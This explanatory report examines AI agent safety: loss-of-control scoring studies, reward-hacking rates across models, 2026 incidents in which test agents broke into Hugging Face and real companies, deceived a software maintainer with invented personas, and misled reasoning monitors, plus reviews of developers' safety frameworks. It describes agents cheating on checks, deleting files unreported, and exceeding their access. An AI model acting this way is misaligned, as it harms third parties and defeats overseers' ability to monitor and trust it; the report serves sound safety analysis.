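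The models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.84 with their average failure rates, which means the scores account for about 71% of the variation in failure rates between models. When the researchers compared scores and failure rates for each model in each scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57, and the scores accounted for only about 32% of the variation. The score is therefore more useful for choosing between models than for predicting which tasks a model is likely to fail.

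Even the higher figure is uncertain, because a standard calculation with 13 models gives a plausible range of roughly 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the models also belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so they do not count as five independent pieces of evidence.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its greater tendency to evade monitoring. Most models were good at recognising their situation, with an average score of 0.71. They scored much lower for hiding their abilities (0.18) and sabotaging monitoring (0.21).

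The researchers then used the scores to improve safeguards for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, which had failed in 32% of the simulations. Extra training on its weakest aspects of motive reduced the failure rate to 25%, with little loss of general ability. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect reduced it to 30%, and both measures together reduced it to 22%. Because more than one run in five still ended in harm that the monitor missed, an operator would still need to limit what the agent can reach.

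Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the score in contained simulations, not against real losses of control. A real case could be fully observed only after containment had failed, when it might be too late to prevent catastrophe. They call for more realistic simulations and say that multiplying the factors does not capture interactions between them. The study shows that short tests can predict the results of longer tests, but nobody has shown that short tests predict what happens in deployment.

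The design has other weaknesses. In one published example, the agent's standing instructions told it to keep a hidden copy of malicious software that it was supposed to destroy. An agent that complied was following its operator, so this would not be a control incident under the US agencies' definition. One of the curiosity tests also gives a model a higher risk score for asking for clarification of an unclear request, which the six cyber agencies want agents to do.

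### How often agents cheat

Agents also break rules in much more ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking, which means satisfying the check on a task without doing the task properly, or crossing a boundary to get it done. Gray Swan lists the test under loss of control and reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

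*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Nobody had attacked the agent or told it to delete other people's work. The example closely resembles the overnight deletions that a hazard analysis would look for.

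The table combines results from Gray Swan's page with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

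The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so the choice of model can matter as much as many security controls. But an average can hide cheating that is concentrated in a few scenarios. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%. A company that used it mainly for that one task would see cheating far more often than the tracker's average.

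Most cheating in these tests is far from catastrophic. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the report's reason for taking it seriously, which is that the same habit could do more damage where the stakes are higher. InternetUA also mentions research by Anthropic in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. This supports the concern, though we can't tell from a cheating rate alone how far a particular model would go.

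AISI looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking ability, where models must stay within set limits. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. For GPT-5.4 the rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which suggests that training methods affect how often models cheat. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the AI monitor that counted the attempts may have missed some. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so an operator needs logs as well as the agent's own account.

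NIST, NSA and CISA recommend clear instructions as a safeguard, and *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested how well such instructions work. The study ran 22 models once on each of 23 hacking tasks under each of three versions of the instructions, for 1,518 runs in total. Cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Instructions take little effort to add, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest version.

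Four models cheated more often when given anti-cheating instructions. Some of these increases may be due to chance, because with only 23 runs per model and version, one extra case raises a model's rate by more than four percentage points.

Measured cheating rates also depend on how carefully auditors check the runs. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of the runs that passed under ordinary instructions, whereas an earlier NIST audit of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, had found it in only 0.3%. The audits covered different runs, so the gap doesn't show how much cheating NIST missed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both human and AI judges can be unreliable. It builds detectable opportunities to cheat into the tasks, so that a program can identify when a model takes one. This makes the count more reliable, but only for the kinds of cheating the designers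 included.

### What a low rate means over many runs

Suppose the invoice company's agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tracker, and the company runs it 1,000 times a month. The company should expect about 0.008 × 1,000 = 8 runs with cheating each month. The chance of at least one in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the chance of cheating in a single run. For 100 runs, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%, which leaves a 55% chance of at least one failure.

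| Number of runs | Chance of at least one failure at 0.8% | Chance of at least one failure at 8.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 57% |
| 100 | 55% | More than 99.9% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

A security control can change these figures substantially. If a permission limit stopped nine out of ten failures from taking effect, the rate would fall to 0.08%. The company could then run the agent 1,000 times with the same 55% risk it previously had after 100 runs.

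The formula assumes that every run is equally risky and that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. The expected number of eight depends only on the test's average rate holding for the company's own tasks.

Repeated attack attempts are often not independent. When CAISI tried each of its five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80%. If every attempt had been independent with a 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%. Some attacks evidently had little chance of success however often CAISI repeated them, so the 57% average did not apply equally to every case.

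Failures can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt to cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A company with many connected agents might therefore go several months without a failure and then have dozens in one afternoon. It needs a way to stop the whole group as well as individual agents.

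Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes many test runs. An agent that fails in 1% of runs still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without a failure. A tester therefore needs roughly 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to be equally confident that it is below one in 10,000. Few customers could run that many tests for each task they give an agent.

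### Where the tests fall short

Repeating a test does not help if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better in it. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the decoys in OpenAI's test, but a model that recognised them as decoys might also have left them alone.

Tests could also overstate misconduct if a model breaks rules in an obvious exercise that it would follow in a real company. AISI found that models often described prohibited actions as permitted, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, so it could not establish whether they had. Cheating can also make an agent look more capable than it is, and AISI notes that it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

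Simulations leave out much of what happens in a real organisation. In the hijacking competition, attackers saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they wanted, but the agent had only one turn to respond. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Real attackers usually know less but may have weeks to try, and real companies may have approval rules or forgotten permissions that a simulation omits.

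More realistic tests carry their own risks, because an agent with internet access can affect real people. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents in a British evaluation had taken unauthorised actions online. Testers have to choose between an artificial environment, which may not reveal important behaviour, and a realistic one, which they must contain as carefully as a product.

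Results also go out of date quickly. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a set of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. New attacks can reverse such gains, which is a good reason to repeat the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the hijacking competition up to August 2026. In November, Gray Swan tested 24 models in another public competition, where success rates ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt.

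Huang and colleagues published their study in the same month, but the OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5.2, and OpenAI was already releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. A customer who switches to a new model needs new test results for it, preferably on the tasks the customer will give it.

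## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their limits

In the summer of 2026, several tests of agents' hacking skills harmed or endangered people and companies uninvolved in the tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an agent at AISI tried to deceive a software developer, and Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had entered real companies' systems. In each case, the testers had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Because the incidents involved real victims and failures of real safeguards, they provide evidence that simulations cannot.

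### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Instead of solving the tasks, its agents began looking for the answers, guessed that Hugging Face might have them, and broke in to get them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) said it had never planned to release the research model.

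Between 11 and 13 July, the agents gained administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's systems, took passwords and other credentials, and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to a forensic analysis cited by The Decoder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that the intruder had altered the public models and datasets on its site, but the company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. The agents also used accounts on four other services.

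*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the outside review, which found that about 1,200 agents from separate test environments took part in unsanctioned activity.

The test environment had no direct internet access, and OpenAI monitored its network for signs of intrusion. But OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. The agents also ran without two safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products: instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. Isolation was therefore the main barrier, and it failed when agents found previously unknown flaws in supporting software.

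OpenAI had several warnings before the breach.

| Date | What people or monitoring tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity | Staff traced it to ExploitGym, and the responders on call advised that the run could continue |
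| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and fixed the flaws they knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | No alert | Agents reached the internet again |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped ExploitGym and, a day later, connected the agents to Hugging Face |

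Monitoring tools raised two alerts in the two weeks before the breach, so better alerts alone would not have prevented it. During a hacking test, strange network activity is easy to mistake for part of the test. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise how significant the messages between agents were. Under the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, organisations should verify containment before they resume. OpenAI restarted its tests after two days of repairs, and the new containment failed in less than a day.

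Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced it, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the two companies compared the stolen credentials and found they were probably investigating the same incident.

OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported they had shut down the whole family of research models, but on 29 July they found another version still running. A complete register of models and their locations, like the one the EU's Code requires for unreleased weights, would have made this oversight less likely.

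Some of OpenAI's later changes address the delays before the breach. The company is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may stop an activity. Carlucci and colleagues had found that developers' public documents named nobody with the authority to pause a model. OpenAI is also building a tool to halt every test of a particular kind at once, and it now puts two separate layers of network isolation around risky tests.

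OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident. An early warning also helps only if somebody acts on it, as the June alert shows.

### The British test with open internet access

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute was comparing two simulated networks in which agents solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. In ten of the 122 runs, which covered seven models, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations.

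| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the task | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented people to pressure the person who approved changes. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The person it was trying to deceive refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More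 Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The developers' filters against hacking were off. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. The barrier between the agents and AISI's other systems held, and no agent tried to break through it.

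AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the activity had begun on 25 July, so agents had up to three days to act before anyone intervened. The alert came from general security monitoring, as AISI did not monitor the tests themselves while they ran. AISI concluded that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered this soon enough as models improved.

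Mistakes in the instructions contributed to the problem. In some runs, the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. At OpenAI, too, difficult tasks seem to have encouraged cheating. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

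AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs the tests and their environments. Testers must now justify internet access instead of receiving it by default. AISI describes these changes as one phase of continuing work, and not all of its tests have resumed.

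Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reports that OpenAI disclosed further incidents, including a break-in to a real website, on the day AISI published its account of its case. OpenAI said the incidents happened in other organisations' tests, under conditions that did not reflect ordinary use.

### Claude in a simulation that was partly real

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents across six runs. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January.

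All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's network. It was told that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but it was given no limits on where it could look. The internet was available because Anthropic and the partner had misunderstood each other about the configuration. The filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses for its products were off, although the models had received their usual safety training.

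| Model | What it affected | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered the systems of a company that shared the fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
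| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually concluded that the company was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abandon its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

The fourth case suggests an easy safeguard, which is to give agents a way to stop. The six cyber agencies want agents to stop and ask a person, but an agent can do this only if its designers have made it possible.

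Nobody noticed these incidents for weeks or months. Anthropic initially reached two of the first three victims, and neither had detected the intrusion. The site where Mythos 5 published its software removed it automatically after about an hour, but nobody traced it to Anthropic. Anthropic's first search, which relied on an AI agent, missed the January incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious as these.

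In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, because Claude had reason to believe that its targets were simulated. In its later assessment, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it had relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its beliefs. It now faults the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for being willing to risk harm to complete a task.

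Anthropic based the new view partly on experiments in which it restarted a model from the middle of an incident and changed what it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model, which had stopped by itself in July's account, continued its attack in most of the repeated runs, so its earlier restraint may have been luck. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to attack when it saw signs that the attack was unauthorised.

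Anthropic then tested which safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth:

- New monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.
- The hacking filters of a later product, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three.
- The product feature that checks an agent's autonomous actions would have blocked two.
- Monitors that check a model's reasoning afterwards for sabotage or recklessness would have missed Mythos 5, because its reasoning convinced them that the targets were simulated.

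Carlucci and colleagues had warned that an agent's explanation can influence a human reviewer. Here, an agent's explanation misled an AI reviewer in the same way, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI's estimate of what its monitoring would have caught. However, OpenAI monitors actions as well as reasoning, which should make its monitors harder to mislead.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers, and briefly paused its own, then resumed both under new rules. Tests should have no internet access by default, and testers have to check this before each evaluation. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, state what is in and out of bounds, and monitor every run as it happens. Limits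 must also be given as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone has left a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would be false in that case.

### Failed isolation and excess access

OpenAI's isolation failed. At AISI, no barrier failed, because the agents already had the internet access they used. Their access (what they could reach) exceeded their authority (what they were allowed to do). Anthropic's case lies between the two, because the company intended to isolate its agents, but an open connection left no barrier to break.

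| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | None directly | Open | None |
| Why agents could reach outsiders | Isolation failed | AISI had given them access | Someone had left a connection open |
| Who first noticed | Hugging Face | AISI's security monitoring | Anthropic, in a later review |
| Time until the tester found out | About nine days after the break-in began | Up to three days | About seven months in the oldest case |
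| Measures most likely to have helped | Several independent barriers, and verified containment before restarting | Narrower permissions and monitoring during the test | A check of the partner's set-up, and monitoring during the test |

The distinction matters for audits because a tester who checked only whether agents could break out of AISI's environment would have found nothing wrong. At the imaginary invoice company, an agent might be able to email anyone but have authority to email only suppliers. If it emails a journalist, it has exceeded its authority without breaking the firm's isolation, and the remedy is to limit the addresses it can use.

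Existing frameworks contain most of the measures that would have helped. In AISI's case, the most relevant is least privilege, which both the Cybersecurity Framework and the British Code include. AISI's agents needed to download tools, but not to create accounts or message strangers. A list of approved destinations would have prevented much of this behavior, though it would have made the tests somewhat less realistic.

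For OpenAI, the relevant outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework is network protection. OpenAI had a control for this, so it would have met a framework that required only that a control exist. Defence in depth, which Ee and colleagues recommended in 2023, addresses the actual weakness. After the incident, OpenAI also concluded that an organisation should never assume any single control is fully reliable.

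Anthropic's failure concerns suppliers, which the Cybersecurity Framework also covers. Neither Anthropic nor its partner checked an assumption they both relied on. The best remedy is a simple test before each run, in which someone tries to reach the internet from inside the environment to confirm that they can't.

The draft European standard assumes a malicious third party, so it would hardly apply to the developers in these cases. For the victims, these incidents were ordinary intrusions, and Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible.

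### Permissive tests or a stubborn problem

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the incidents involved systems that were built to hack and did so in permissive settings. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, thinks that similar behaviour across developers suggests a problem that is hard to fix. Better test environments would solve most of the problem if Mitchell is right, but the models would also need to change if Hobbhahn is.

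There is good evidence for Mitchell's view. The testers had asked for attacks, removed the filters against them and, in AISI's case, provided the internet connection. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test and found that running its models with the software and instructions of its coding product could cut their tendency to break into systems outside the task by more than 99%. These results are preliminary and come from the company that sells the product, but they suggest that the setting strongly affects how often models break into such systems.

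However, some of the behaviour began in tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, OpenAI asked an agent in training to fill in a spreadsheet. The agent needed files from the internet, which it was not allowed to access, so it tried to get around the restriction. Another agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, and it took administrator rights it had not been given so that it could change the time. The visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October also came from a form-filling exercise.

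Training is a likely explanation, and it would apply to more than one company. OpenAI found that it had unintentionally rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and they did so more often as training continued. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause, and it found no single root cause for the way Mythos 5 reasoned.

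The problem may persist in newer models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Astra had a clean record in OpenAI's decoy test, which evidently did not guarantee good results in other tests.

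Hobbhahn's point about different developers is also limited, because the main incidents involved models from only two companies, which ran similar tests. The other five models AISI tested did nothing outside the task, but this is only weak evidence that they are safe. If each of their 44 runs had carried the same one-in-35 risk as a run of GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of seeing no incident would still have been 28%.

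Mitchell's reading explains well why the incidents were so serious, and customers will probably see far fewer break-ins of this kind. But it doesn't explain the case of the agent with the spreadsheet, as Hobbhahn's does. Hobbhahn's reading is also the safer assumption for designers of safeguards, who have to plan for agents that overstep during ordinary office work.

### Why the incidents do not give a rate

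There was about one incident per 23,500 runs at Anthropic (six in the 141,006 runs it first reviewed) and about one per 12 at AISI (ten in 122). AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times as high, but neither rate is the chance that an agent will exceed its limits.

One reason is that the two organisations counted different things. Anthropic searched a wide variety of tests for serious cases in which Claude entered real systems. AISI counted every action outside the task in one evaluation where all the agents had internet access. In AISI's evaluation, one agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the ten runs with problems are not independent evidence.

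The count of known incidents is also incomplete. Anthropic looked for its cases only after OpenAI had disclosed one, and OpenAI's became known after Hugging Face had announced a break-in. A company with no known incidents may therefore be safer than the others, or it may not have searched its records.

Even an accurate rate for these tests would not apply directly to customers, because the tests selected for persistence. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. In OpenAI's tests, agents were more likely to probe their surroundings the longer they worked. Most customers give agents shorter tasks that have a solution, and use models with their filters on. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything.

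In other respects, ordinary use is riskier than permissive tests. A company's agent may already hold the passwords to its email, files and bank account, so it can do damage without breaking into anything. Ordinary use also involves far more runs, so even if a product's safeguards made serious breaches a hundred times rarer per run than in those tests, customers could have many more of them in total. Each affected firm may see only one.

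## Outside reviews of developers' frameworks and risk reports

Outsiders learned of the summer's incidents only after agents had reached real systems. Outside reviewers can look for weaknesses earlier by examining developers' frontier safety frameworks and risk reports. Researchers have graded the frameworks of 12 companies, and the evaluation organisation METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

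### Grading twelve frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), working at SaferAI, graded the frameworks of the 12 companies that did so. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not kept the promise. SaferAI had rated AI companies once before, in 2024.

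They used 65 criteria from an earlier proposal for adapting risk management from nuclear power, aviation and banking to AI. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total score. The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score a company would get if it copied the best passage any of the 12 companies had written on each criterion.

| Group | What the graders looked for | Median | Highest score | Peer ceiling |
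|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | A search for known and unknown dangers, and an account of how each could cause harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated limit on acceptable risk, with measurable thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards against theft, misuse and loss of control, with evidence that they work | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
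| Risk governance | Clear responsibility for decisions, people who can challenge them, and audits | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Each criterion has a checklist, and scores run from 0% for a framework that never mentions the subject to 100% for an exemplary treatment. For example, Anthropic got 100% for saying how often it would test its models, because it set the interval both in months and in added computing power. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" it. Two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked all of them for consistency. The researchers published their reasons for each of the 780 scores.

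Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational because aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop the practices it measures. The field's immaturity can't fully explain the low scores, though, since a company could score three times the median using only commitments its competitors have already made.

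The frameworks did fairly well on decisions about whether to develop or release a model, where 10 of the 12 scored at least 50%. They did very poorly on searching for unknown dangers through open-ended testing, where no company scored above 10%. No company stated what probability of catastrophe it would tolerate. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for instance, includes a number of deaths but no probability. Seven companies did not mention internal audits of AI risk.

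### Loss of control in the grades

Safeguards against loss of control were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median of 6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, and nine companies scored 10% or less. Most described research they hoped to do. OpenAI listed properties that would make a misaligned model safe, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but gave no measurements that would show whether a model had them.

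Some companies treated loss of control differently from other risks in the same document. xAI said how much damage from misuse it would consider unacceptable but set no such limit for loss of control. Google DeepMind exempted its exploratory thresholds for misalignment from its criteria for accepting risk. Cohere left out autonomy and self-replication because it considered research into them immature.

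These safeguards are one part of one group of criteria, so a company's overall score is weak evidence about them. The security score can mislead too. Amazon scored highest for preventing theft or escape of its models, at 74%, after giving nearly three pages of details such as its encryption standards, but encryption does little about an agent that misuses its own account.

### What a good grade proves

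Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process but did not assess the quality of that process, so a company could earn credit for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. NVIDIA scored 75% on emergency procedures partly because it promised regular safety drills, but the graders could not check whether it held any. xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document, although it had committed to sharing test results.

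Scores can also understate what a developer does. xAI and Naver both scored 0% for security measures because they gave no details, though both must have some. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which also considered research and other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Google DeepMind's framework uses more discretionary language, which lowers its score here but may have little to do with how its engineers work.

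Small differences between companies' scores mean even less. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one from "partially addressed" (25%) to "moderately addressed" (50%) would add 25 ÷ 65, or about 0.4 points, to the total. Three such changes could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this, and readers can check their reasons for G42's scores.

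A low grade is therefore more informative than a high one, because it shows that, whatever the company does in private, it has made no commitments to which outsiders can hold it.

### Whether the scores have moved

SaferAI's two gradings can't show whether companies improved between 2024 and 2025, because the first covered research papers and other public documents and the second covered only frameworks. The 2025 study did find that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. For example, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, left them out.

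The 2025 scores are out of date for at least one of the leaders. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. On the same criteria, the new version would probably score below the old one's 50% for halting development, because it drops the promise to pause. Regular risk reports might raise its scores for transparency, so its overall score could rise or fall.

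*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended these revisions as necessary for flexibility. He was answering the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, not the graders, but the disagreement is the same. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic when the technology is uncertain, but they object that outsiders then can't predict what a company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Laws like California's SB 53 may make this worse, because a developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to write a vague one.

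### How a risk report makes its case

A risk report goes further than a framework because the developer has to defend a conclusion about particular models. In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models had attacked real systems.

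The August report is 186 pages long. In it, Anthropic bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, six of which concern what the models can do, how they behave and what would stop them.

| Basis | What Anthropic claims | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly | They may have hidden some abilities, or a larger model may suddenly gain new ones |
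| Observed behaviour | The bad tendencies Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and severe ones that it has missed are very unlikely to be present in most situations | The models may recognise tests and behave better in them |
| Safeguards | Monitoring, isolation and code reviews would probably prevent a catastrophe in most cases | Some activity may escape monitoring |

The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that there is little risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned.

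Suppose Anthropic uses a model to write software for training its successor. To sabotage that work, the model would have to be able to hide a serious flaw in the code, be inclined to do it, and get the flaw past the monitors and reviewers. If Anthropic can rule out any one of these, it can rule out the sabotage.

The three parts of the argument differ in strength. Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model is misaligned in most of what it does and nobody has noticed. In that case, the argument depends mainly on the model being too weak to cause one or on such misalignment being rare.

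Anthropic bases its claim that such misalignment is very unlikely on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of the finished models. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose a misaligned model has a one-in-five chance of passing each of two checks. If the checks are independent, it passes both one time in 25. But if it passes by recognising tests, and can recognise both, its chance of passing both may still be close to one in five.

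Anthropic's own disclosures weaken parts of the case. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several failures the company reported, including agents with unrestricted, unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which would undermine both tests of its behaviour and any monitor that reads what it writes.

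### METR's verdict on the August report

METR published its review of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this view mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well.

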